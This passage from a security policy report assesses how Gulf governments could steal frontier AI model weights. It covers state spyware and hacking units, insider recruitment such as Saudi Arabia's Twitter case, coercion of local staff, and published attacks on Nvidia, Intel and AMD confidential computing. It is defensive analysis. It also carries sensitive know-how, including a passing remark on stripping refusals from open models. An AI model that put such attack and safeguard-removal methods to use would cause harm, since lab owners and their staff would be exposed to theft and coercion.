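Saudi Arabia relies even more on bought tools. It reportedly paid $55 million for Pegasus in 2017, and the following year Citizen Lab discovered a Saudi operator, which it named KINGDOM, using the software against dissidents abroad. One of them was Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London. Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* recounts that he received messages with links to KINGDOM and that his phone was then infected.

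In January 2026, a British court decided *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a case about spyware that, according to Saini (2026), gave its operators access to everything on two phones, along with their microphones, cameras and location. *Judge awards British critic of Saudis $4.1 million*, in The Record, reports that the judge found a "compelling basis" for concluding that Saudi Arabia had "directed or authorised" the hacking. Saudi Arabia had stopped taking part after losing its claim to immunity from the court's jurisdiction, so nobody contested the evidence at the end. But another judge had reached the same view in 2022, on the balance of probabilities, while the kingdom still had lawyers in the case. Saudi Arabia appealed on immunity but did not challenge the factual findings.

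The hacking allegation against Saudi Arabia that is most relevant to an American technology company is also one of the weakest. In 2020, consultants working for Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, concluded with "medium to high confidence" that a video file from the crown prince's WhatsApp account had compromised Bezos's phone in 2018. They found no spyware on the phone, and other specialists criticized the analysis. The Saudi embassy called the claim absurd. In a better-documented case, Saudi intelligence accessed data inside Twitter through employees rather than malware.

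Other cases have no proven sponsor. Spyware from the Israeli company Candiru targeted at least 45 devices at Al Jazeera, the Qatari news network, in 2024 and 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Citizen Lab Traces Zero-Click Candiru Spyware Infections at Al Jazeera* (2026). The attackers delivered it through ordinary online ads that sent attack code only to devices on a target list. Citizen Lab linked the attacks to Candiru with high confidence but named no government. It had tied earlier Pegasus attacks on the network's journalists to Saudi and Emirati operators with medium confidence, which makes Qatar's neighbors obvious suspects. But Al Jazeera has many enemies, so the Candiru case shouldn't count for or against anyone's rating.

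### Qatar

Qatar appears in these cases mostly as a victim, and the main allegations against it concern hired spies. The Associated Press reported in 2021 that Qatar had employed Kevin Chalker, a former CIA officer, and his company Global Risk Advisors to spy on rival World Cup bids and soccer officials. One operation involved someone posing as a photojournalist, and another used a fake Facebook profile of an attractive woman. Chalker denied any illegal surveillance. Elliott Broidy, an American political fundraiser who had criticized Qatar, also accused the country and Chalker of stealing and leaking emails in 2017 and 2018. Both denied it, and American courts dismissed the case against Qatar because foreign states are usually immune from such suits.

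Even if all of this is true, stealing one person's emails takes no more skill than a competent criminal has. Qatar could probably buy better tools, but there is no public evidence that it runs a hacking unit comparable to the Emirati one.

### Phones and clusters

Almost all the confirmed successes are against phones, and a hardened cluster is a very different target. Tens of millions of people carry the same phone with the same software, so one flaw exposes all of them, and companies can profit by finding such flaws and selling them to governments. Nobody sells a ready-made kit for breaking into a frontier lab's weight servers, which run the lab's own combination of software. The lab also lets few people in and can watch every connection, while a phone's owner has no security team. An intruder would have to get through several systems in a row and then move terabytes out, whereas a phone's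 most interesting contents may fit in a few gigabytes.

Hacking phones can still be a first step toward the weights. According to HSToday, the Karma operators also took login credentials and authentication tokens, the digital codes that keep a user signed in, and used them to get into email and cloud storage accounts. An engineer's phone may hold the same kind of codes for a lab's systems. RAND already scored tricking staff out of a login as one of the easiest attacks. Labs can tie each login to a physical key and an approved computer, so that a stolen code doesn't work elsewhere. A lab with staff in Abu Dhabi should assume that the government can read their personal phones and make sure that access to a phone is not enough to reach anything important.

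Ordinary networks are harder to break into than phones but easier than clusters. Evenden's team got into Qatari ministries in about 2015, and Stealth Falcon later compromised at least one government body and attacked a defense company in Turkey, though Check Point describes that attack only as an attempt. These are serious targets, but there is no reason to think the ministries had anything like the defenses RAND describes at SL3. No public case shows a Gulf service breaking into a hardened data center or stealing anything as large as a frontier model's weights over a network.

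### A rating

RAND doesn't rate individual countries, so rating the Gulf states means comparing what they have done with what an OC4 operation requires.

| Needed for an OC4 operation | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and legal cover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A large team of its own | Probably; it had about 35 Americans by early 2016 | Not shown | Not shown |
| Zero-days | Yes, in 2016–17 and, if Stealth Falcon is Emirati, in 2025 | Through spyware vendors | Not shown |
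| Its own attack tools | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Entry into foreign government networks | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| Entry into a hardened network | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

The UAE probably belongs at the low end of OC4 for remote attacks. It has run a professional hacking unit for more than a decade, replaced Karma within months when it stopped working, and apparently developed its own tools after the Americans left. Saudi Arabia looks like an OC3 attacker that can buy OC4 tools for hacking phones. Qatar is probably OC3 as well, though the evidence is much thinner.

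The best argument for a lower Emirati rating is that OC4 describes the standard operations of leading cyber powers, and the UAE isn't one. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, assessed ten countries in 2023. According to a summary in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, it found that the UAE and Saudi Arabia used cyber tools for intelligence, especially surveillance, but showed no world-class strengths in other areas. It also considered both well placed to buy foreign cyber services. A rating that depends on purchases can fall quickly if a vendor cuts off the customer or the American government prosecutes the people the customer hired.

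Researchers and prosecutors mostly learn about operations that went wrong. The Turkish zero-day is public because somebody uploaded the file to a malware database, and the inside accounts of Project Raven end in 2019. If an Emirati service has improved since then, its best work would have left few public traces. There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that the UAE can mount an OC4 operation today, and a one-in-three chance that OC3 describes it better. OC5 seems very unlikely, since no known Gulf operation comes close to that scale.

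A developer choosing defenses should still plan for OC4. If the UAE's capabilities are even slightly above OC3, a site at SL3 could lose its weights to a purely remote attack. At a site in Abu Dhabi, a cooperative technician or a tapped cable could also let hackers skip some of the hardest steps.

### What AI hacking tools change

The UAE paid Americans up to half a million dollars a year because few people could do the work. Leading AI models can now find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them, so a government can get some of that skill by paying for computing instead. This helps rich states with few experts more than it helps the United States or China, which already have thousands. Saudi Arabia and Qatar probably have the most to gain.

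AI will help with some kinds of attack more than others. In RAND's scores, OC4 attackers were already very likely to find zero-days, so cheaper ones don't change much. They were clearly less likely to exploit code flaws in the system that controls access to the weights. Few outsiders have studied that specialized software, so an AI model that can read unfamiliar code quickly could make a real difference. AI agents can also do the slow work after a break-in, such as mapping a network and sorting through stolen files. Staying unnoticed will still be difficult, because many attempts at once set off alarms.

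So far, the public evidence from the Gulf is about attacks on these states, and mostly concerns their volume. In February 2026 the UAE said it had stopped a series of attacks by terrorist groups that used AI to develop "sophisticated offensive tools". Claims Journal's *UAE Says It Foiled a Wave of Cyberattacks on Vital Sectors* (2026) notes that the authorities didn't identify the groups or give the number of attacks. After the war with Iran began, daily breach attempts against the country rose to between 600,000 and 800,000, about three times the earlier level or more, according to a summary on daily.dev. Such counts include a lot of automated scanning that would never have succeeded. The analysts cited in the summary thought AI was helping attackers send better phishing messages and probe more systems, though not necessarily do anything more sophisticated. Their assessment dates from the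 spring, and the models have improved since.

All this hostile traffic makes it slightly easier for a host government to hide its own intrusion. A security team at a Gulf data center has to pick out one careful intruder among hundreds of thousands of crude ones, and if it does, it will suspect Iran first.

Gulf security services would struggle to use the best models for hacking because American companies run those models on their own servers, where they can record what customers do and block hacking requests. An Emirati team that used a lab's model to attack the same lab would reveal its plans to that lab. The team could instead download an open model, remove its refusals and run it privately on local chips, but that model would be weaker. Stolen weights would let the team run a frontier model privately, so the hacking ability of frontier models is another reason to steal their weights.

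Defenders also have some advantages. A lab can use its newest model on its own code months before outsiders can use the model, and it has the source code, which an attacker often lacks. These advantages matter more when the system is small. If the machines that hold the weights run only a small amount of approved software, AI tools could check nearly all of it, and mathematical proofs could rule out whole classes of flaws. AI may well have made remote theft harder for a lab that has done this work.

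But a data center also contains software the lab didn't write, in the cooling plant, power supply, door locks and network equipment. The makers of these systems may take months to fix a flaw, and local contractors may take longer to install the fix, because some updates require shutting down machines that customers are using. Attackers with AI tools can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack faster than that. Labs should keep these systems on networks with no route to the weights, at home as well as in the Gulf.

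AI probably puts the UAE more firmly at OC4 and brings Saudi Arabia and Qatar close to it, at least against ordinary corporate networks. It doesn't bring any of them to OC5, where much of the advantage comes from planted agents, tampered hardware and years of preparation.

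## Recruiting and pressuring local staff

In 2014 people close to the future Saudi crown prince wanted to know who was behind some anonymous Twitter accounts. They found Twitter employees who could look it up, so they did not have to hack the company. A Gulf government that wanted model weights could try the same at a data center. It could also threaten the staff in ways the Saudis couldn't threaten Twitter employees in San Francisco, because people who work in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh live under the local government's laws.

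### Who can reach what

The companies behind Stargate UAE have published little about who will employ whom there, so this table describes common practice at large data centers, adjusted for the Gulf.

| Role | What they can reach | Usual employer |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Doors, cameras and visitor logs, rarely a computer | A local security company with a state license |
| Hardware technicians | The servers, spare parts and failed drives | The site operator or a staffing contractor |
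| Power, cooling and cleaning contractors | Plant rooms and their control systems; the computer halls under escort | Local firms and equipment makers' agents |
| Network engineers | Switches, traffic records and the limits on outgoing data | The cloud company inside the cluster, a telecom carrier outside it |
| System administrators | Server software, logins and backups; sometimes the weights | The cloud company or the AI lab, often in another country |
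| Managers | Staff rosters, access lists, choice of vendors, exceptions to the rules | The site operator, with a counterpart at the cloud company |
| Visiting researchers | Code, experiments and colleagues' conversation; sometimes the weights | A lab, a university or a large customer |

Only system administrators and some researchers normally handle the weights as a file, but a theft takes several steps, and people in other roles can help with them. A network engineer can explain away an alarm, and a guard knows who was in the building at night. Managers, who are easy to overlook, approve exceptions to the rules, and a signed exception rarely looks suspicious afterwards. What a technician could extract from a server depends mostly on the hardware's protections. Visiting researchers are a bigger risk to know-how than to weights.

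Many of these people will be foreigners. According to a workforce estimate cited in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), around 15 percent of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 percent in the United States. Most guards, cleaners and technicians in the UAE also come from abroad, largely from South Asia, the Philippines and Africa.

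### What a host state can threaten or offer

Most foreign workers in the Gulf live there on a permit that their employer sponsors. If they lose the job, they have to find another sponsor or leave, usually within a few months. The UAE now gives some skilled professionals ten-year "golden" visas that don't depend on an employer, and since 2021 Saudi Arabia has let many workers change jobs without their employer's consent. These reforms made workers less dependent on their employers, but the authorities can still cancel a permit and deport its holder without having to explain why in public. If a technician's salary supports relatives in Kerala or Manila, a police officer's hint about deportation may be enough to get the technician to cooperate, and it would leave no evidence.

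The authorities can also stop someone from leaving the country. Saudi police arrested Saad Almadi, a retired project manager with American and Saudi citizenship, in Riyadh in 2021 over tweets he had written in the United States. A court sentenced him to 16 years in prison, later raised to 19. The authorities released him in March 2023 but did not let him fly home until November 2025. His American citizenship gave him little protection, probably because Saudi Arabia treats dual citizens as its own.

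A government can pressure people who have left the country by targeting relatives who are still there. Saad Aljabri, a former senior Saudi intelligence official, lives in Canada. Saudi Arabia barred two of his children from leaving in 2017, when they were teenagers, arrested them in 2020 and then sentenced them to prison. Aljabri says the government is using them to force him to return. A Saudi engineer at an American lab's headquarters could face similar pressure, so keeping the weights out of the Gulf would not remove this risk.

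Security laws give officials a legal means of pressuring local staff. Saudi Arabia's 2017 counterterrorism law covers acts that disturb public order or undermine national unity, and Emirati law has similarly broad offenses against state security. An official can therefore credibly tell a worker that refusing to cooperate is a crime. Chinese law requires citizens to help the country's intelligence services. The Gulf states hardly need such a law, because few people there could refuse and then win in court.

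The case of Matthew Hedges shows that the UAE will imprison even a citizen of a close ally. Hedges, a British doctoral student at Durham University, was researching the UAE's security policy after the Arab Spring. Officers arrested him at Dubai airport in May 2018 as he was leaving the country and held him for at least five months, mostly in solitary confinement. He says that interrogators gave him drugs, made him confess to being an MI6 officer and pressed him to spy on Britain for them. In November a court sentenced him to life in prison after a hearing of about five minutes. The UAE pardoned him five days later, under heavy British pressure, but still insisted that he was a spy and denied mistreating him.

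If Hedges's account is right, the Emirati authorities tried to recruit him as a source inside his own government while he was frightened and in detention. That attempt matters more for data centers than his prison sentence does. The case was front-page news in Britain for weeks, and the British foreign secretary threatened diplomatic consequences. So a Gulf government that wanted help at a data center would more likely choose one of its own citizens or a worker whose home government has little influence. There is no public case of a Gulf state doing this to a data center employee, though the victim of a successful attempt would have strong reasons to stay quiet.

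Offers may work better than threats, since a willing source is less likely to panic or confess. The UAE paid Project Raven's American hackers very well, and a bribe of a few million dollars would be trivial next to the value of a frontier model. Citizens may also help out of loyalty. An Emirati engineer may see a request from the security service as a patriotic duty, and the state or a company close to it may well have paid for their degree.

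### How Saudi Arabia recruited inside Twitter

The Twitter case is the best-documented example of a Gulf state recruiting insiders at an American technology company. One of the two employees, Ahmad Abouammo, went to trial, and the appeals court's account of the evidence is in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026). The other, Ali Alzabarah, fled, so no court has tested the allegations about his role.

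Abouammo, an American citizen, managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for a group of Saudi entrepreneurs. One of them was Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, who is now crown prince. Binasaker first asked for help getting the prince's account verified, an ordinary request for someone in Abouammo's job. That December they met in London, and Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which he later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption.

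Twitter's internal tool Profile Viewer showed employees a user's email address, phone number and IP address, which can reveal the user's approximate location. Abouammo began using it to look up @mujtahidd within a week of the London meeting and continued until February 2015. He also looked up an account that had impersonated a Saudi official. In February 2015, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father. He sent the same amount again in July 2015 and January 2016, after Abouammo had left the company.

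Investigators never recovered the WhatsApp messages between the two men, and the trial judge acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that Abouammo passed on what he saw. But the circumstantial evidence was considerable. Abouammo also told the FBI that the watch was cheap and worth about $500, and he created a false invoice for one of the payments while agents waited downstairs in his house.

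Alzabarah appears to have been much more productive. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Wu (2019), describes how Ahmed Almutairi, an intermediary who ran a Saudi social media company, contacted Alzabarah in February 2015 and took him to dinner. Almutairi wrote online that Alzabarah was the only Saudi working at Twitter. In May, Alzabarah flew to the Washington area at the request of the prince's office and stayed for less than 12 hours. Within a week he began looking up users. By November he had accessed the data of more than 6,000 users, about 5,500 of them on a single day in June. Saudi police had already sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of these accounts.

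One of the FBI's best pieces of evidence was a note that Binasaker, whom the complaint calls "Foreign Official-1", saved in his email. It described four Twitter users whose data Alzabarah had accessed a few hours earlier, including where some of them were and what devices they used. At least some of the details were newer than anything Twitter had officially given the Saudi authorities, or were about users whose data the Saudis had never requested.

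Alzabarah was a site reliability engineer. His job was to keep Twitter running, which is close to what a system administrator does at an AI data center. He had no work reason to open individual accounts, but he seems to have kept access to Profile Viewer under older, looser rules. After the affair, Twitter restricted the tool to people who needed it.

His private notes suggest that money wasn't his main concern. According to Wu, he complained that the Saudis gave him no credit and wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. He also wanted help with a problem of his father's that he thought a phone call to the right person could solve. A foreign spy service could match a bribe but not this kind of help, which only the Saudi state could provide.

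Twitter confronted Alzabarah on December 2, 2015. He said he had looked up the accounts out of curiosity, and he worried about his visa, which Twitter sponsored. The company took his laptop and put him on leave. That evening, FBI agents watched him drive around with an associate who was phoning Saudi officials. The next morning he left for Saudi Arabia with his wife and daughter and resigned by email on the way. Within a month he was working for the prince's charitable foundation, on a team that monitored and manipulated social media.

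The consequences for users may have been severe. At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, an aid worker, over a satirical Twitter account, and that he had since disappeared.

Prosecutors charged the two employees and Almutairi in November 2019. They believed Alzabarah and Almutairi were in Saudi Arabia, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, so the warrants for them were of little use. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, fraud and money laundering, and acquitted him on five others. He was sentenced that December to three and a half years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Twitter employee sentenced for taking bribes to monitor ‘users of interest’* (2022), and had to forfeit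 $242,000.

The appeals court upheld all the convictions in December 2024 but threw out the sentence and ordered a new one. On June 11, 2026, the US Supreme Court (2026) reversed that judgment and sent the case back. The justices agreed unanimously that prosecutors should have brought the false-invoice charge in Seattle, where Abouammo wrote the invoice, not in California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight* (2026). Courthouse News notes that this charge was the only issue before them. The ruling therefore casts no doubt on the evidence that he worked for the Saudis.

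A data center's customer records, like the email addresses Alzabarah looked up at Twitter in San Francisco, are far smaller than model weights. A government could recruit an administrator at an inference site to read what dissidents or rival officials ask a chatbot, using almost exactly the method that worked at Twitter.

### Hiring quotas

Both governments require private companies to employ their citizens, mainly to reduce or prevent unemployment. But such a quota could also put people with close ties to the state into a data center.

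| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main quota | 10 percent of skilled jobs by the end of 2026, at companies with 50 or more employees | Varies by industry and company size |
| Technical jobs | No separate quota | 25 percent in IT and telecom occupations, 30 percent in engineering |
| Reserved for citizens | None of the main data center roles | Private security guards, among others |
| Penalty | 10,000 dirhams (about $2,700) a month for each missing Emirati | Loss of access to foreign work permits, plus fines |

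The UAE counts managers, professionals, technicians, clerks and sales staff as skilled, so data center engineers are part of the total, but the company decides which jobs Emiratis fill. An operator with 200 skilled employees needs 20 Emiratis and could meet the target with accountants, lawyers and people who deal with ministries. It could also pay the fine of $32,000 a year for each missing employee, a small expense for a campus that costs tens of billions. Companies in free zones, where many foreign technology firms register, are exempt. Smaller information technology firms have had to hire one or two Emiratis, a heavier burden for a specialist contractor with 30 people.

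Saudi Arabia's rules cover jobs much closer to the machines. The 25 percent quota applies to technical occupations, including programming, technical support and network jobs, at any company with at least five people in them. A team of 20 network and support staff in Riyadh would need five Saudis, and the company couldn't meet the quota by hiring Saudi accountants instead. A firm that falls too far below the quota can't bring in foreign engineers or renew their permits, so a rich operator can't simply pay to avoid it. Guards must be Saudi, so the people who control entry will be subject to Saudi law wherever they travel.

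Neither country's quotas require a company to give any citizen access to the weights. Administrators who work from another country are not on the local payroll, so they shouldn't count toward the total. But the quotas give the state an innocent reason to suggest candidates, and the UAE runs a program, Nafis, that matches Emiratis with private employers and tops up their salaries. A security service could easily place someone in a company this way.

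A foreign technician on a one-year contract may be easier to frighten than an Emirati with a secure job and influential relatives, so it would be a mistake to treat citizens as the main danger. A lab that kept Emiratis away from sensitive work and gave it to migrants on employer-sponsored visas might be less secure, and would offend its hosts.

### Which defenses still work

Developers have a standard set of defenses against insiders. Most of these defenses rely on the police helping the employer, or at least staying neutral.

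Vetting suffers most from losing government help. A background check looks for debts, crimes and foreign ties that a spy could exploit. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard goes from basic checks for the lowest tier of staff to verified interviews with the applicant and references for the highest. They present this as the best private approximation of a government clearance. In the Gulf, the state that holds the criminal records might also be planting the applicant, and it can prepare the references. Vetting also can't predict a threat that starts after the person is hired. An employee with no debts and a clean record still needs a visa, which the state can threaten to revoke. If the company keeps the vetting results in the country, they can also help the host state, because they amount to a list of each employee's weaknesses.

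Two-person rules hold up better, depending on who the two people are. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to sign off on decisions about sensitive data, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). This stops a spy who has recruited only one of them, but not a government that can call both into a police station. The rule would still work against such a government if the second person lived and approved requests abroad, and if neither could overrule the other in an emergency, since an official could create an emergency to get around the rule.

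Least privilege means giving each employee only the access that the job requires. It is probably the best single defense here, because an employee who is threatened can't hand over anything they can't access. Twitter would have lost far less if its engineers had not been able to open thousands of user profiles. But someone has to be able to repair the system when it fails at night, and that person tends to accumulate access. A lab would need to check everyone's permissions, including managers', every few weeks.

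Remote administration by the US operator would put the most powerful accounts beyond the reach of the local police, but the people who handle the hardware would still be within it. Rotating staff from the US on three-month postings, while their families stay home, would give recruiters little time and the host state fewer ways to apply pressure. But rotation also brings more people through the site, and each needs a visa, so the government learns who is coming and can turn away anyone it dislikes.

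Monitoring can catch a coerced employee as well as a greedy one, as long as the logs go to people outside the country who can act on them. Giving staff a safe way to report pressure would also help. An engineer in California who gets a strange offer from a foreign official can call the FBI, but in Abu Dhabi the equivalent call would go to the government that made the offer, and telling a foreign company about it might itself break Emirati law. An operator could let staff send a discreet signal that immediately suspends their access, so they have nothing left to hand over. It should also promise to move them and their families out of the country and keep paying them, though this would not help someone already under an exit ban.

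American labs have insiders too, and Saudi Arabia recruited Abouammo and Alzabarah in California. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that the United States has no federal requirement for background checks on people with access to AI data centers. A former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets also shows that an employee can take valuable material without much sophistication. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge upheld the conviction, called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", and dismissed the espionage charges because the evidence didn't prove that the engineer meant to help the Chinese government. A site in Texas isn't safe from recruitment, but a recruiter there has to avoid the police, and the target can refuse without risking deportation or prison. When Twitter caught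 Alzabarah, he had to leave the country within a day, which he wouldn't have had to do in Riyadh.

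## Physical access to the machines

A technician who agrees to help the police can open a server but may not be able to read the weights inside. Whether they can depends on where in the machine the weights are at that moment and which hardware protections the developer has turned on.

### From the drive to the chips

A careful developer encrypts the weights on its drives, so a stolen drive is useless without the key. To start the model, the server decrypts the weights and copies them into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the calculations. Most of these are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory. A one-terabyte model needs at least six of those chips, so one server can hold the whole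 model.

An AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a thief who removes a chip does not get the weights. To get them, the thief needs either the decryption key for the stored file or access to a machine that is still running.

On an ordinary server, a running model's weights are unencrypted in main memory and on the connections between chips. Asad and Grunseid point out that the server's administrators, or anyone with physical access, could read them there. Confidential computing closes some of these gaps.

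| Where the weights are | Who can read them on an ordinary server | Who can read them with confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Storage drives | Anyone with the drive and the key | The same |
| The main processor's memory | Site administrators; anyone with equipment on the circuit board | Not administrators, but possibly someone with equipment on the board |
| Connection from main processor to GPUs | Anyone who taps it | Nobody without the session keys |
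| The GPU's own memory | Site administrators | Only approved software, unless someone opens the chip package |
| Connections between GPUs in a server | Anyone who taps them | Nobody without the keys on Nvidia's current Blackwell chips; anyone who taps them on the older Hopper chips |
| Network between servers | Anyone who taps it, unless the developer encrypts it | The same |

A spy who tapped the connections between GPUs while a model was answering requests would mostly capture intermediate results, which are less useful than the weights. During training, the GPUs may also repeatedly exchange pieces of the weights.

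Published accounts disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) said that Blackwell GPUs encrypt it, at a time when no cloud company offered those chips with confidential computing. *CloakLM* (2026) describes the weights as plaintext on both Hopper and Blackwell, with access controls that determine which software may read them. The later account is probably right because, as it explains, the chip needs the weights for every calculation, and decrypting them each time would be far too slow.

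This memory is in the same sealed package as the processor, and that packaging is its main protection against a person with tools. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of Nvidia's H100, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) consider opening the package technically difficult and likely to ruin the chip. They also note that Nvidia's system is not meant to stop such attacks. A well-funded state laboratory could practice on chips it had bought for itself.

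### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing tries to lock out whoever runs the server, including its owner. On Nvidia's systems it works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key into each GPU. Software on the server never sees this key.
2. When the machine starts, the GPU loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.
3. The main processor, from Intel or AMD, creates a confidential virtual machine. This is a sealed-off part of the server, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the site's administrators don't have.
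4. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.
5. The hardware produces a signed report on what it is and what software it has loaded. Nvidia's verification service compares the report with a list of known good values. This check is called remote attestation.
6. If the report passes, the developer sends the key that decrypts the weights.

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the check as typically happening once, when the machine starts. The developer can do its part of the last step from anywhere, so a lab could keep its keys in California and send one to a server in Abu Dhabi only after that server had passed. The site's operator could then run the machines, replace parts and bill for the electricity without being able to read the model.

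Even when everything works, the arrangement doesn't protect the weights from the lab's own engineers, who control the software inside the sealed part. And the report identifies the hardware and software but not the building, so it is the same for a server in the lab's hall as for one in a government basement.

### Coverage and cost

Nvidia has extended the protection to more chips with each generation. Gu and colleagues could use it with only one H100 at a time. Blackwell servers cover up to eight linked GPUs. Nvidia advertises its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. Nvidia also offers a version for AI labs, "Confidential Bare Metal", in which the lab controls the machines and doesn't have to trust the company that provides them, which in Abu Dhabi could be G42.

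The first phase of Stargate UAE may not get these protections. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists an Intel or AMD processor with the right security features as a requirement. When the partners announced Stargate UAE in 2025, they said it would use Nvidia's GB300 racks, whose main processor is Nvidia's own Grace. Nvidia's recent descriptions of the technology mention Blackwell servers with Intel or AMD processors, and the Vera Rubin racks, but not the Grace ones. Unless Nvidia has made other arrangements, the first GPUs in Abu Dhabi would have to rely on guards and locks. Abilene's GB200 racks have the same processor, but American police have jurisdiction there.

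Speed is no longer a good reason to leave the protection off for inference. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in this business, measured a loss of 1 to 3 percent on a well-configured server. Nvidia's own tests on the newer B300 found losses of 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the number of simultaneous users and the length of their requests. The slowdown comes from communication rather than calculation. Every job that the main processor sends to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, and the chips must encrypt what they send each other. The loss reached 30 to 40 percent with serving software that had not been adjusted for this, a result that could easily persuade a lab that the protection was impractical.

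Training loses more performance because the chips exchange data constantly. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent on eight GPUs but didn't test traffic between servers, which a real training run requires. On a $30 billion campus, a 3 percent loss is like leaving $900 million of it idle, and a 13 percent loss is like leaving nearly $4 billion idle. A lab would probably accept the lower loss for a site abroad, but the higher one is another reason to train at home.

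### Three attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on the processors that confidential computing depends on. Each attack used a small device placed between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Researchers | Equipment cost | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory |
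| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Up to about $1,000 | The secret key behind Intel's attestation, also on DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private firm | Under $1,000 | Intel's attestation and AMD's protected memory on current servers with DDR5 |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) cites an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for this kind of equipment and says hobbyists could now build it from second-hand parts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the WireTap team extracted a key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as fully trusted. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace and that an attacker might reach the circuit board through data center maintenance staff or government surveillance.

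The worst result for AI companies was in TEE.fail, which ran unprotected GPU workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation check with a report from a GPU in a different computer. The attack compromised the Intel processor beside the GPU rather than the GPU itself, and the check relies on that processor's signature. If a lab in California sends its key to any machine that passes the check, it could send the key to a machine the host state controls, and the host would not need to open a chip package.

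Nobody has demonstrated any of this on a working AI cluster. The researchers used their own machines and had no time limit. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) repeats a description of TEE.fail as an attack that takes three minutes but also requires control of the server's operating system. At a real site, somebody would also have to switch the server off to install the device, and a remote operator would see it go offline. That wouldn't be very suspicious in a hall with thousands of servers, where some fail every day.

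Intel and AMD didn't dispute the findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope, and SecurityWeek reports that AMD takes the same position. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable for a product designed to protect customers from a cloud company's software and administrators, but the product is not much help where the host state controls the data center's guards.

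No real fix has appeared since. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't repair the memory encryption on existing processors with an update. The weakness exists because Intel gave up some protection so that a server could encrypt up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Sakurai (2026) wrote in *TEE Anchor* in September that waiting for a hardware fix was unrealistic. Some attacks may not need physical access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, cites a 2026 paper on extracting a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors using software alone. The 2025 results may not apply to the Vera Rubin racks, which have different processors, but no physical test of them seems to have been published yet.

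The workarounds of 2026 instead prove who manages a machine. In Sakurai's design, the owner signs a certificate for each processor's unique identity number, and the developer checks it along with the usual report. The extra check takes a few milliseconds. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one for cloud companies. With any of these, a server in a government basement would fail the check even if it presented a report forged with a stolen key, as long as the key came from a machine that wasn't on the owner's list. The host state would have to tamper with one of the lab's own servers. But Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the owner's machines and leaves the owner responsible for keeping them out, which a company in Abu Dhabi can't guarantee.

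### Entry, perimeter and time

The host state can use its own laws to enter a data center, while a foreign spy needs a cover story. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, a public prosecutor rather than a judge usually authorizes a search, and the Saudi prosecutor reports to the king. The police can seize equipment as evidence, as American police can, but American police normally need a judge's warrant.

State agents could enter quietly without a criminal case. Fire inspectors, labor inspectors and accident investigators all have ordinary reasons to visit, and a site manager who turned them away would have trouble keeping the site open. The war with Iran has added better pretexts. A missile alert empties a building within minutes, and after a strike soldiers might close the site for days to look for unexploded munitions. Damaged servers also have to be removed from the site, and their drives may be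 intact.

The state also controls the area around the building. It can restrict who reaches the site by road, cut the power and delay American engineers at the airport. Because the local guards also answer to the state, door logs and camera recordings may be worthless as evidence.

A host government's biggest advantage may be time. A burglar has perhaps an hour, but a host government can visit ten times over a year, learn the layout, and practice on identical hardware between visits. These conditions are close to those in which the academic attacks worked. Putting data halls inside mountains wouldn't help here, because the host would guard the entrances.

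### Neighbors in the building

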